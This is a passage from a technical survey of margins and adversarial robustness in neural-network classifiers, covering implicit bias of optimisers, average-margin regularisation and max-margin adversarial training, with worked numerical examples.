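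### Data on which every solution is fragile

The normalised margin can even rise while the distance to the boundary shrinks. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites proofs by Frei and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that gradient flow in some settings leads to KKT points whose input-space margins are smaller than they could be. A simple case with perpendicular inputs shows how this can happen.

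Take n inputs of length R, half of them positive and half negative, with every pair at right angles. Any two are √2·R apart, so the nearest-neighbour classifier has a margin of about 0.71R at each one. Now train a two-layer ReLU network without biases,

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_j v_j\, [w_j \cdot x]_+ .$$

At a KKT point, the weight vector of each neuron must satisfy

$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, g_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

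where g_ij is 1 if neuron j is active on input i, 0 if it is inactive, and anything in between if the neuron is exactly at its threshold. Suppose v_j is positive and a negative input x_i contributes to the sum. Since the inputs are perpendicular, w_j·x_i is then negative, so the neuron is inactive on x_i and g_ij is 0, which contradicts the assumption. Neurons that vote positive are therefore built only from positive inputs, and neurons that vote negative only from negative ones. The output at every training input is exactly +1 or −1.

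An attacker who starts at a positive input can step back from it by s and, at the same time, move by t towards each of the n/2 negative inputs. The output falls from 1 to

$$1 - \frac{s}{R} - \frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{R}.$$

The contributions of the negative inputs add up in full, but the moves are at right angles, so the whole perturbation has length only √(s² + nt²/2). The shortest perturbation that brings the output to zero has s = t and length R/√(n/2 + 1). With 10,000 inputs, that is 0.014R, a fiftieth of the distance the nearest-neighbour classifier achieves. This limit applies to every KKT point and every training input.

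Among these KKT points, a larger normalised margin can come with smaller margins. A network with one neuron per input has margins of 0.014R. A network with one neuron for the sum of all positive inputs and one for the sum of all negative inputs has a normalised margin 71 times as large, which is the highest possible, but its margins are only 0.010R. Combining the inputs this way saves parameters but also gives an attacker a single direction that works against a whole class.

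Changing the activation function can change which solution has the smallest parameters. Suppose each neuron computes [w·x]₊³/‖w‖² instead of [w·x]₊. A neuron that points at the sum of m perpendicular inputs has a cosine of only 1/√m with each of them, and cubing makes this partial match much weaker. Covering all m inputs with one neuron now takes a total parameter size of m^1.5, compared with √m for ordinary ReLU and m for separate neurons under either activation. The solution with the smallest parameters therefore uses a separate neuron for each input. Cubing also means that an attacker gains nothing by spreading small moves over many inputs. The best attack goes halfway towards one input of the other class, and every margin is 0.71R.

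| Two-layer network, perpendicular inputs | Solutions covered | Margin with 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no biases | every KKT point | at most 0.014R |
| ReLU, no biases | largest normalised margin | 0.010R |
| cubed activation, no biases | largest normalised margin | 0.71R |
| ReLU with biases, one neuron per input | built by hand, not trained | 0.71R |

In the last row, each neuron responds only when the component of x along its own input exceeds 0.29R, so moving x slightly towards many inputs has no effect. Some of the fragility in the first two rows may therefore come from leaving out the biases.

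The averaging solution is still a KKT point with the cubed activation, so Lyu and Li's theorem doesn't determine whether training ends at 0.010R or 0.71R, which depends on the path training takes. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds solutions with a certified radius of constant order for shallow networks with polynomial ReLU activations and clustered data.

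The example shows that a network can complete the margin maximisation that the theorems describe and still have a boundary very close to every input. It can't be used to predict the margins of an image network, because its inputs are perpendicular. Pixel values are never negative, so two raw images usually have a large positive inner product.

### Two neurons and two inputs

Smorodinsky and colleagues chose a setting in which the two kinds of margin agree, so that only speed can go wrong. The data are a negative input at −1 and a positive one at 1, and the network is

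$$\Phi(x) = [w_1 x + b_1]_+ - [w_2 x + b_2]_+ .$$

The network has biases but is still homogeneous, because the output weights are fixed and scaling the other four parameters scales the output. The boundary with the largest margin is at 0, and its margin is 1. Gradient flow converges to that boundary once the exponential loss, averaged over the two inputs, is below 0.5. Gradient descent with a fixed step size of at most 0.5 also converges to it under the same condition, but slowly. For almost every starting point, the gap to the largest margin after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, the same rate as for linear classifiers.

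When each neuron is active on only one of the two inputs, the boundary lies at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting point, and the denominator grows like ln t. With biases that start at zero, as is standard, the boundary begins in the ideal place. Training then moves it away, because the neuron with the smaller weight has the larger loss and learns faster, and only later does the boundary creep back. Iterating the update rules from w₁ = 2.85 and w₂ = −0.25 with a step size of 0.3 gives roughly:

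| Steps | Boundary | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Some starting points are worse. In 10,000 simulated runs with random starting weights, 2,368 reached a small loss. According to the theory, the limit of the numerator is above 1 in about 10% of such runs. The denominator then has to exceed 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its ideal position, which takes on the order of 10⁴³ steps.

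Smorodinsky and colleagues call this convergence prohibitively slow, and it is for anyone who wants the last few per cent of the margin. They also argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since a large network can contain this small one. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it. In the run above, however, a million steps give 91% of the best margin. A 9% shortfall could not by itself explain why an image network has no robust accuracy at 8/255. The mismatch between parameters and distances can reduce the margin far more, as with the perpendicular inputs.

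### The optimiser decides which norm counts

Few large networks are trained with plain gradient descent. Developers of language models mostly use Adam or, increasingly, Muon. Adam divides the step for each parameter by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Muon rescales the step for a whole weight matrix so that all the step's singular values are equal. Soudry and colleagues found a small data set on which Adam fits the data but doesn't approach the support vector machine's solution.

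Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, worked out which solutions these methods favour if the learning rate decays fast enough. The limit is again a KKT point of the problem above, but with a different norm replacing the Euclidean length of θ. For Adam, the norm is the largest absolute value of any parameter. For Muon, it is the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The proofs assume that the direction of the parameters converges, which nobody has shown for Adam or Muon. In an experiment with two-layer networks classifying 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd, gradient descent, Adam-like methods and Muon each reached the largest margin when it was measured in the norm that the theory assigns to them.

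Papers on optimisers call Adam's preference a bias towards the "ℓ∞ margin", which is easy to misread. The ℓ∞ norm here measures the parameters, not the perturbation. For a linear classifier, keeping the largest weight small protects against ℓ1 perturbations, whose length is the sum of the absolute changes. With the inputs (2, 1) and (−2, −1) again, the margins are:

| Training | Direction of the weights | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
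|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.50 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Logistic regression, Adam with a decaying rate | (1, 1) | 3.00 | 2.12 | 1.50 |
| Network with two parameters per weight, smallest parameters | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Here Adam gives the smallest margin of the three against an attacker who can change every feature a little, which is the usual threat for images. Its margin is the largest of the three when the attacker's total change is limited, as in the PDF attacks of Biggio and colleagues, which add keywords.

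Adam can maximise a different margin at the learning rates most people use. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) lets the learning rate vary as t^α. For a three-layer network without biases, the earlier result holds when α is below about −0.67. Between −0.67 and −0.17, it holds under an extra condition on the gradients. Above −0.17, which includes a constant rate (α = 0), Adam maximises a weighted ℓ2 margin whose weights depend on the training run.

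The cause is Adam's running average of squared gradients. At these learning rates the loss falls exponentially, and the gradients shrink so fast that the large ones from early in training continue to dominate the average. The relative step sizes of the parameters then become fixed at values set by the early steps. On a simple linear network with one unit per layer, Gronich and Vardi could make the final direction reach any point in a region by changing only the starting parameters. They proved that no fixed norm describes what Adam maximises on such networks.

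This analysis leaves out the small constant that Adam adds to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If training runs long enough, that constant dominates the divisor and Adam should behave like gradient descent. In experiments of up to a million steps with the usual constant, slower learning-rate decay still gave a smaller margin in the ℓ∞ norm of the parameters. It is unknown how any of this affects distances in input space for deep networks, and Gronich and Vardi list adversarial robustness among their open questions.

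### Adversarial training reaches a chosen margin sooner

For linear classifiers, we can compare the speed of ordinary and adversarial training. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) move each training input by a distance r in the worst ℓ2 direction before every gradient step. If r is below γ, the largest possible global margin, the classifier reaches a global margin of r after a number of steps that grows only polynomially in 1/(γ − r).

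The argument is simplest for the perceptron, an old algorithm that updates w only when it meets an input whose margin is at most r. Assume that all inputs have length at most 1. Each update moves w by at least γ − r in the best direction, so T updates move it by at least T(γ − r). Over the same updates, the length of w grows to at most (1 + r)√T. The first quantity can't exceed the second, which gives

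$$T \le \left(\frac{1+r}{\gamma - r}\right)^2 .$$

With γ = 1, reaching a margin of 0.9 takes at most 361 updates, and reaching 0.99 takes at most 39,601. For ordinary gradient descent with a gap of c/ln t, if reaching 0.9 takes T steps, reaching 0.99 takes T¹⁰.

To illustrate how slowly ordinary training increases the margin, Charles and colleagues use a single positive input at (1, 0) and starting weights (0, c). They state that the margin stays below r for all t < exp(c/(1 − r)), which for c = 1 and r = 0.9 is about 22,000 steps. This is wrong, because the second weight never changes and the first grows roughly like ln t, so the margin passes 0.9 at the ninth step. With one input, the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks like 1/(ln t)². The general claim that ordinary training is slow still holds, because Soudry and colleagues show that on other data the gap shrinks only like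 1/ln t.

The speed comes from combining adversarial inputs with gradient steps. If the learner instead picks any classifier that fits all the original and perturbed inputs so far, the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, because it may have to rule out a huge number of small-margin classifiers one at a time.

How much this helps depends on r. If r is above γ, no linear classifier can achieve it. If r is well below γ, the margin rises quickly to r and then grows more slowly. In experiments by Charles and colleagues on a synthetic data set and on measurements of iris flowers, progress beyond r was again logarithmic. Feng and Paudice proved a matching result for ℓ∞ attacks. With any constant step size, the weights approach their robust max-margin direction at a rate of at least ln ln t/ln t. With two positive inputs at (½, ¼) and (½, ½) and an attack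 radius of ¼, the weights approach that direction no faster than this rate. Adversarial training can therefore reach a specified margin quickly if it is well below γ, but it approaches the largest margin slowly.

In ordinary logistic regression, the loss eventually falls at every step, however large the step size. Feng and Paudice showed that this can fail for large steps under ℓ∞ attacks. They constructed data on which the adversarial loss keeps going back up, however long training runs, because many tiny weights jump back and forth across zero. For any number of steps T above a minimum, they also found a data set on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. This rules out a guarantee for all data, but the data set has about 16T⁴ features, or 1.6 billion for a hundred steps, so the result does not imply that ordinary problems behave this badly.

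## Does raising the smallest margin shrink the others?

Gradient descent on a linear classifier eventually maximises the smallest margin, but this doesn't determine what happens to the others. Wu and Yu argue that the others shrink, so that ordinary training raises the smallest margin but lowers the average, and that the low average makes networks fragile.

### How two inputs can turn a boundary

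Put 200 inputs in the plane. One positive input lies at (1, 2) and 99 lie at (10, 0). The negative inputs are their mirror images, one at (−1, −2) and 99 at (−10, 0). The best boundary passes through the origin, so the support vector machine needs the shortest w with

$$w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 10\,w_1 \ge 1.$$

The answer is w = (0.2, 0.4), which meets the first constraint exactly and exceeds what the second requires. The two inputs near the origin therefore determine the boundary, and the other 198 do not affect it. Deleting the two inputs near the origin turns the boundary by 63 degrees and raises every remaining margin from 4.47 to 10. *Maximum Margin Principal Components* (2017) repeats an old criticism of the minimum margin, that it depends critically on a few training points.

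The average depends on all of them. Write m for the mean of y_i x_i, which for classes of equal size is half the difference between the two class means. The average signed margin of a linear classifier is then

$$\frac{w \cdot m}{\|w\|} = \|m\| \cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between w and m. It is largest when w points from one class mean to the other, as in the mean-difference classifier that *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses the same angle to measure how exposed a linear classifier is to attack, and notes that tilting the boundary can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without affecting accuracy.

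| Classifier | Margin at the 2 near inputs | Margin at the other 198 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, w along m | 1.00 | 10.00 | 9.91 |
| Straight, w along (4, 3) | 2.00 | 8.00 | 7.94 |
| Support vector machine, w along (1, 2) | 2.24 | 4.47 | 4.45 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.24 | 5.76 | 5.73 |
| Curved, drawn to favour the 198 | 2.24 | 8.94 | 8.88 |

Raising the smallest margin from 2.00 to 2.24 reduces the margin at each of the other 198 inputs by almost half. Most of this loss comes from requiring a straight boundary. A curved boundary can keep a margin of 2.24 at the near pair and still give the others 8.94.

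For linear classifiers, a short argument explains why training would move down this table. If logistic regression starts at w = 0, the first gradient step weights every input equally, so it points w along m, the direction that maximizes the average signed margin. Further training turns w toward the support vector machine's direction. Unless the two directions coincide, the average must end lower than after the first step, though it need not fall at every step. This argument doesn't apply to deep networks.

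### The digits 0 and 1

Wu and Yu's cleanest experiment is logistic regression on the zeros and ones of MNIST. A linear classifier separates these two digits perfectly in the training set, and its margins can be calculated exactly. The smallest margin kept rising towards the support vector machine's value, but the average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling even after the training error had reached zero. Histograms showed that most of the images moved closer to the boundary.

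The average margin fell on both training and test images, and the test error never rose, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. Wu and Yu observe the trade-off but prove no theorem about it, and they say the two margins need not conflict, for example on a highly symmetric data set.

### The evidence from deep networks

Wu and Yu then trained three models on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they used a multi-class logistic regression, a network with one hidden layer, and a convolutional network. They had to estimate the margins for these models, so they divided each logit margin by the steepest slope found at 51,200 random points around the image and clipped the result to keep any single estimate from becoming too large. In five of the six models, the smallest margin rose while the average fell. The exception was the average for the MNIST convolutional network, which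 only moved between 0.94 and 1.08. They suspect that inaccurate slope estimates explain this exception.

Other figures for that network are also inconsistent. Their attack left it with 87.5% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2. The average margin is the area under the robust accuracy curve, so their attack results imply an average of at least 1.8, but they report 1.01. The attack was probably too weak, because another ordinary convolutional network in the same paper fell to 22.6% at that radius.

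How they count mistakes is a more general problem. The one-hidden-layer network gets only 54% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, so its smallest signed margin on them is negative. When that number rises, the boundary has moved closer to the worst mistake, which doesn't make any correct answer safer. They also average absolute distances, so the average falls whenever the boundary approaches a misclassified image, as it must before the network can get that image right. Neither problem matters much for the zeros and ones, because hardly any of them are misclassified.

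### Rewarding the average

Wu and Yu's remedy is to add a reward for the average margin to the training loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \;-\; \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min\{\tau, d_i\}.$$

φ is an ordinary loss, λ sets the strength of the reward, and d_i is the margin at input i, or zero if the classifier gets that input wrong. The cap τ stops a few distant inputs from dominating the sum. In the example above, the boundary with margins of 1 and 10 has a higher uncapped average than the support vector machine's boundary. With τ = 2 the order reverses, because the support vector machine's capped margin is 2 at every input, while the other boundary's capped margins average 1.99.

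The cap also means that somebody has to choose a radius in advance, which seemed unnecessary with the uncapped average, because the capped average equals the area under the robust accuracy curve from radius zero to τ.

A regulariser might pull the classifier away from the most accurate one, and Wu and Yu prove a result meant to rule this out. Suppose an input is positive with probability η and gets the score α. Its expected loss is

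$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

The loss is Fisher consistent if, whenever η differs from ½, every score with the wrong sign (or zero) has an expected loss strictly above the minimum. With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, minimising such a loss gives the Bayes optimal classifier. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses have this property, and they keep it when we subtract a capped reward for a correct score. The combined loss never rises as the score of the correct class increases, so flipping a wrong-signed score to the more probable side can only lower the expected loss.

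However, the proof treats the reward at an input as a function of its own score, whereas the distance to the boundary also depends on how the classifier labels other points. Suppose that 99% of inputs are at 0 and positive, and 1% are at 1 and negative. A classifier that gets both right has a margin of at most 1 at the positive inputs, while one that ignores the negatives can have a margin of 10. With logistic loss, τ = 10 and λ = 0.1, ignoring the negatives raises the reward by about 0.89 and the loss by only about 0.007. If the reward is for true distances, a flexible classifier can therefore misclassify a rare class, and the consistency result doesn't prevent it.

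For deep networks, they reward a large average margin in the last hidden layer and add a penalty that keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant near 1. On MNIST, the two together raised the average margin of the one-hidden-layer network from 0.80 to 1.41. The Lipschitz penalty alone raised it to 1.36, so the margin reward added only 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the average margin was 0.17 with neither, 0.45 with the penalty and 0.54 with both, while ordinary accuracy fell from 54.0% to 50.4%.

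### An uncapped version and its bound

In *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, Olfat and Aswani (2018) rewarded the average score y_i h(x_i) without a cap. This adds only a linear term to the support vector machine's objective, so the problem is no harder to solve. It also gives every training input some minimum weight in the solution, whereas an ordinary support vector machine gives most inputs zero weight.

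They motivate the method with a bound on new, unperturbed inputs. Let J be the average score, c the largest score that any classifier in the family can give, and K_γ the share of training inputs with a score of at most γ. For any ζ between 0 and 1, with high probability,

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \zeta\left(1 - \frac{J}{c}\right) + (1-\zeta)\,K_\gamma + \frac{4R_n}{\gamma} + \text{smaller terms},$$

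where R_n measures how flexible the family is. Olfat and Aswani read this as a trade-off between the margin and the average margin. But ζ enters linearly, so no mixture gives a lower bound than the better of the two extremes. The average term is also demanding. In the example with 200 inputs and weights of length 1, c is 10, and the support vector machine's average of 4.45 makes that term 55%. Every input has a score above 2, so with γ = 2 the other term is zero.

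Their other theoretical result uses the same geometry as that example, with as many near inputs as far ones. The regulariser lowers the near margin from 2.24 to 1.34 and raises the far one from 4.47 to 9.84. Positive inputs can also occur at (1, −2). A support vector machine trained on (1, 2) but not (1, −2) misclassifies them, and the regulariser corrects this mistake. This advantage disappears once the sample includes near pairs on both diagonals, because the support vector machine then has the vertical boundary without the regulariser. With ten near pairs, the chance that they all lie on one diagonal is about 0.2%.

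On the zeros and ones of MNIST, with a tenth of the training data, the regularised machine had 98.3% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 1, compared with 97.9% for adversarial training and 92.1% for the ordinary support vector machine. Poor tuning may explain much of the ordinary machine's deficit, because it got only 94.0% right with almost no perturbation, which is oddly low for two digits that a linear classifier can separate.

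### Making safe inputs safer

The average margin rises from 3.35 to 5.59 between those two boundaries, but all of the gain goes to inputs that were already safer. The regularised machine protects half of the training inputs against an attacker with a radius of either 2 or 5, while the support vector machine protects all of them at 2 and none at 5. A defender therefore can't decide which classifier to deploy just by picking the higher average.

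The average also doesn't determine where a boundary should go within a gap, as the four-point line showed. With 900 negative inputs on one side of a straight boundary and 100 positive ones on the other, the average does depend on the boundary's position, but worryingly, it rises by 0.8 for each unit the boundary moves towards the rare class, as long as no input changes sides.

A cap helps only if it matches the gap. On the four-point line, τ = 5 makes 15 the unique best position, but τ = 3 and τ = 7 leave a tie from 13 to 17. Gaps of different widths would each need their own cap. Taking the spread into account works better, since the margins have a variance of 4 with the boundary at 15 and 12 with it at 11. Zhang and Zhou (2013), in *Large Margin Distribution Machine*, optimise the mean and variance together, but for ordinary accuracy, not robustness. *On the Optimization of Margin Distribution*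 (2022) argues that minimising the variance can hold back large margins, and penalises the semi-variance, which counts only shortfalls below the average.

In their study of how the boundary moves during adversarial training, Xu and colleagues penalise each input in proportion to e^(−αR), where R is its margin, up to a cut-off. Increasing a small margin therefore reduces the penalty more than increasing a large one by the same amount. On the four-point line, minimising the penalty puts the boundary at 15 for any positive α if the cut-off is large enough. A large α approximates maximising the smallest margin, and an α close to zero approximates maximising the average margin.

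### Later measurements

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measured average margins with DeepFool, an attack that looks for short perturbations. In networks trained without adversarial examples on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the average margin jumped in the first epoch and then declined, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On Fashion-MNIST, the average also fell among correctly classified images. Some of that fall comes from images that have only just become correctly classified and still lie near the boundary, but they judged that this didn't explain all of it. Adversarial training of the same architectures largely prevented the decline, so a lack of capacity can't be the cause. They didn't track the smallest margin, so they replicated only half of the claimed trade-off.

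*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that, for a larger network on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further.

The strongest evidence against a steady decline comes from networks trained for much longer. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, found that robust accuracy can start to rise long after a network has fitted its training data. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the rise began after about 10,000 training steps, and by 200,000 steps robust accuracy was almost as high as ordinary accuracy. Their attack was fairly short and could have stalled. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, saw the same late rise on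 several architectures with the stronger AutoAttack, but for CIFAR-10 only at a radius of 0.0025. If that radius is an ℓ∞ limit, it is less than one brightness step out of 255.

Robust accuracy at a tiny radius can rise while the average margin falls. In the 200-input table, going from the first row to the support vector machine raises robust accuracy at radius 2 from 99% to 100% but more than halves the average margin. The AutoAttack results are therefore compatible with Wu and Yu's. The earlier results of Humayun and colleagues, at ℓ∞ radii from 0.03 to 0.20, are harder to reconcile with a falling average, if the attack can be trusted. The training also differed. Wu and Yu used stochastic gradient descent, whereas Humayun and colleagues used Adam and left out batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations. Adding that layer back removed or greatly delayed the late rise.

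Training that targets robustness directly can also raise some margins while shrinking others. Xu and colleagues took one step of adversarial training on a batch of CIFAR-10 images and measured how each margin changed. Among the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, about 29% had their margins shrink, even though the step had trained on them. Some small margins grew at the expense of others, which is a different conflict from the one between the minimum margin and the average.

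### How to test whether the effect is general

For linear classifiers, the trade-off can be computed for any separable data set. Fix a smallest margin γ and find the largest average that is compatible with it:

$$\max_{\|w\| \le 1} \; w \cdot m \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge \gamma \text{ for every } i.$$

This is a convex problem, and solving it for a range of γ shows how much the average margin falls as the smallest margin rises. If the average margin barely fell on most real data sets, the zeros and ones of MNIST would be unusual.

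In deep networks, the smallest margin may rise while the average falls simply because the same training causes both. To test whether one change causes the other, an experiment could remove the 1% of training images closest to the boundary, retrain, and measure the margins of the rest. If a few inputs turn the boundary towards the others, those margins should grow by more than they do after removing a random 1%. The experiment would have to follow the same correctly classified images throughout, and measure their margins with strong attacks, together with proven lower bounds where networks are small enough. It would also have to cover both optimisers, with and without batch normalisation, over hundreds of thousands of steps.

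## Can training widen each margin in a deep network?

Training a network to widen its margin at every input requires computing how each margin changes with the weights. Computing a deep network's exact margins is impractical, so researchers train on approximations. Stronger attacks later showed that several networks trained this way were less robust than they had appeared.

### Distances from a single gradient

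The cheapest approximation treats the network as linear around each input. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimate the distance from an input x with label y to its boundary with another class j as

$$\tilde d_j(x) = \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_q},$$

where f_j is the score for class j, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input, and the norm in the divisor is the dual of the one that measures perturbations. This is the formula for a linear classifier with the local gradient in place of the weights. The loss charges max(0, γ − d̃_j) for each wrong class, so an input stops counting once its estimated margin reaches γ.

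The estimate is wrong when the slope changes between the input and the boundary. Suppose the boundary is 5 away, and the lead of the correct class after a step δ towards it is (1 − δ/5)³. The lead shrinks quickly at first and slowly later, so the estimate is only 1.67. If the lead is tanh(5 − δ) instead, it barely changes near the input, and the estimate is about 5,500. A network with flat scores around its training inputs can therefore appear to have much larger margins than it does.

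Elsayed and colleagues also simplify training by treating the estimate's divisor, the slope, as a constant, because differentiating the estimate exactly requires second derivatives. This is harmless for a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, because the omitted part of the gradient only changes the length of the weights. In a deep network, however, training raises a rescaled logit margin, and the slope can rise with it, leaving the boundary where it was.

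Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, improve both parts. They use the DeepFool attack, taking up to six linear steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and stopping when the label changes. In the first example above, six steps raise the estimate from 1.67 to 4.56. In the second, the first step goes far past the boundary and the search stops, so the estimate is still 5,500. Yan and colleagues also differentiate through the whole search. On MNIST, this lowered a small network's error to 0.90%, compared with 1.46% without the second derivatives and 1.79% with ordinary training. Elsayed and colleagues had found that leaving out the second derivatives made almost no difference on MNIST. Both comparisons are of accuracy on unperturbed digits.

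Yan and colleagues also compared rewarding all the margins in a batch with rewarding only the smallest. With a linear reward, using all the margins raised the error on MNIST to 2.26%, while using only the smallest lowered it to 1.28%. With an exponential reward, which already gives small margins more weight, the choice made little difference (0.94% against 0.90%). On three CIFAR-10 networks, the full method raised the ℓ2 margin, as measured by DeepFool, from 0.15–0.21 to 0.24–0.30. Training had targeted DeepFool's perturbations, so a different attack might have found shorter ones.

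Elsayed and colleagues tested robustness with a one-step gradient attack and a repeated version of it. On ImageNet photographs, at a perturbation size of 0.1, their network was 44% accurate under the one-step attack, and an ordinary network was 33% accurate. The ordinary network's 33% accuracy suggests that the attack was weak, because strong attacks usually fool such networks even at a third of that size.

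In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) applied the loss to the input layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network, and tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞. Robust accuracy was 14.29% under an improved gradient attack and zero under AutoAttack. Starting with a period of ordinary training and then using a heavily weighted exponential penalty raised these figures to 49.26% and 0.13%. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that misclassified points lie close to the images but the gradients don't lead an attack to them. Brooks and colleagues recommend both additions, but the AutoAttack results don't support either.

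### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues search for the boundary itself and train at the point where they find it. Their method, MMA training, aims to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{correct } i} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{\text{wrong } j} J_\theta(x_j, y_j),$$

where d is the margin, J is an ordinary loss and β is a weight. An input leaves the first sum once its margin reaches the cap d_max. Apart from constants, this sum is the capped average margin that Wu and Yu reward.

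For a correctly classified input x, let δ* be the shortest successful perturbation, the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. The point x + δ* lies on the boundary, where the correct class ties with a rival. If a training step lowers the loss at that point, the correct class wins there, and the boundary has to move farther out. With φ for the logit margin, the exact rate is

$$\nabla_\theta\, d = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \varphi(x + \delta^*)}{\|\nabla_x\, \varphi(x + \delta^*)\|_q}.$$

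Raising the correct class's lead by 0.1 at the boundary point moves the boundary by about 0.1 if the slope is 1, but by only about 0.01 if the slope is 10. Ding and colleagues derived a version of this for smooth norms such as ℓ2. Their printed formula lacks a minus sign, but their algorithm moves in the right direction. Xu and colleagues gave the form above, which also covers ℓ∞.

The argument assumes that there is only one shortest successful perturbation. An input at 10 with boundaries at 5 and 15 has two, and moving only one boundary farther away leaves the input's margin at 5.

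In practice, MMA training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss at x + δ*. Ding and colleagues replace the highest rival score with a smooth maximum, which moves the boundary slightly closer to the input, so the distance to it is a lower bound on the margin. On this soft boundary the correct class has a probability of exactly ½, so every image gets the same weight. But equal weights leave out the slope in the divisor, so Xu and colleagues object that MMA training doesn't properly follow the gradient of the margin.

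The search for δ* starts with a standard gradient attack of a given length. If the attack fails, the algorithm searches farther in the same direction until the label changes. If it succeeds, the algorithm searches closer to the image. It then repeatedly halves the interval to find the point where the label changes. The algorithm stores the length for each image and starts from it the next time. The crossing it finds in one direction may not be the nearest, so the search can overestimate the margin.

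Training only at boundary points also made scores so flat around the images that the attack had difficulty finding δ*. Ding and colleagues therefore added the ordinary loss on unperturbed images, giving it a weight of one third and the MMA loss two thirds. This made the scores fall more steeply towards the boundary.

On the four-point line, the added loss does not move the upper boundary from 11 if the cap is above 9. The nearest wrong point is then 11 for both the positive input at 10 and the negative input at 20. Training on the first input pushes the prediction at 11 towards positive, and training on the second pushes it equally hard towards negative, so the two cancel. They should cancel if the goal is a large average margin, because the average is the same for every boundary position from 11 to 19. Only the loss on the unperturbed inputs moves the boundary towards 15, because the input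 at 10 has the weaker score.

### What a fixed radius does to a margin

Ding and colleagues also analyse ordinary adversarial training with a fixed radius r. Their loss is the negative of the logit margin, which is zero on the decision boundary. Let ρ be the highest loss within distance r of an input before a training step. If the step lowers this maximum, it takes a longer perturbation to raise the loss to ρ. If r equals the input's margin, ρ is zero and the length of the smallest such perturbation is the margin itself. If r is below the margin, ρ is negative, so the loss reaches ρ before the boundary and the length is a lower bound on the margin. If r is above the margin, the loss reaches ρ beyond the boundary and the length is only an upper bound.

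A rising bound doesn't guarantee a rising margin in either case. Suppose the loss at distance δ is δ − 5, so the margin is 5. With r = 3, the worst loss is −2. An update might lower the loss at distance 3 to −2.5 but make it rise so steeply beyond that distance that it reaches −2 at 3.2 and zero at 4. The lower bound has then risen from 3 to 3.2, while the margin has fallen from 5 to 4. The margin cannot fall below 3, because every point within that distance is still classified correctly, but there is no such minimum when r is above the margin.

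Ding and colleagues conclude that training with a fixed radius neglects inputs whose margins are smaller than the radius, but this happens only in some cases. With the boundary at 11 and a radius of 4, adversarial training moves the input at 10 to 14, which is on the wrong side, and the input at 20 to 16, which is on the right side. The larger loss at 14 pushes the boundary towards 15, even though the radius is four times the margin at 10. Training with the same radius does neglect the close pair at 0 and 2, because it moves each input well past the other, and with a simple linear score the loss is then lowest when the score is the same everywhere.

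A network that Ding and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a fixed ℓ∞ radius of 24/255 ended with 10.90% accuracy, barely above chance for ten classes. Raising the radius gradually over the first 50 epochs gave 58.36%, so the collapse was avoidable on the same data. MMA training with a cap of 32/255 kept 84.36% accuracy. MMA training is much less sensitive to its cap than adversarial training is to its radius, which is useful when the size of the attacks is unknown.

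### The reported gains

Ding and colleagues followed 500 random CIFAR-10 training images and estimated their ℓ2 margins after every epoch. At the end of training, 20.4% of the images had margins below 0.05 with MMA, compared with 37.8% with a fixed radius. Sampling error alone can't explain this difference. But a smaller fixed radius would have made the comparison fairer, because the one used was 2.5, five times the usual test radius, and the theory predicts that such a large radius works poorly for images with small margins.

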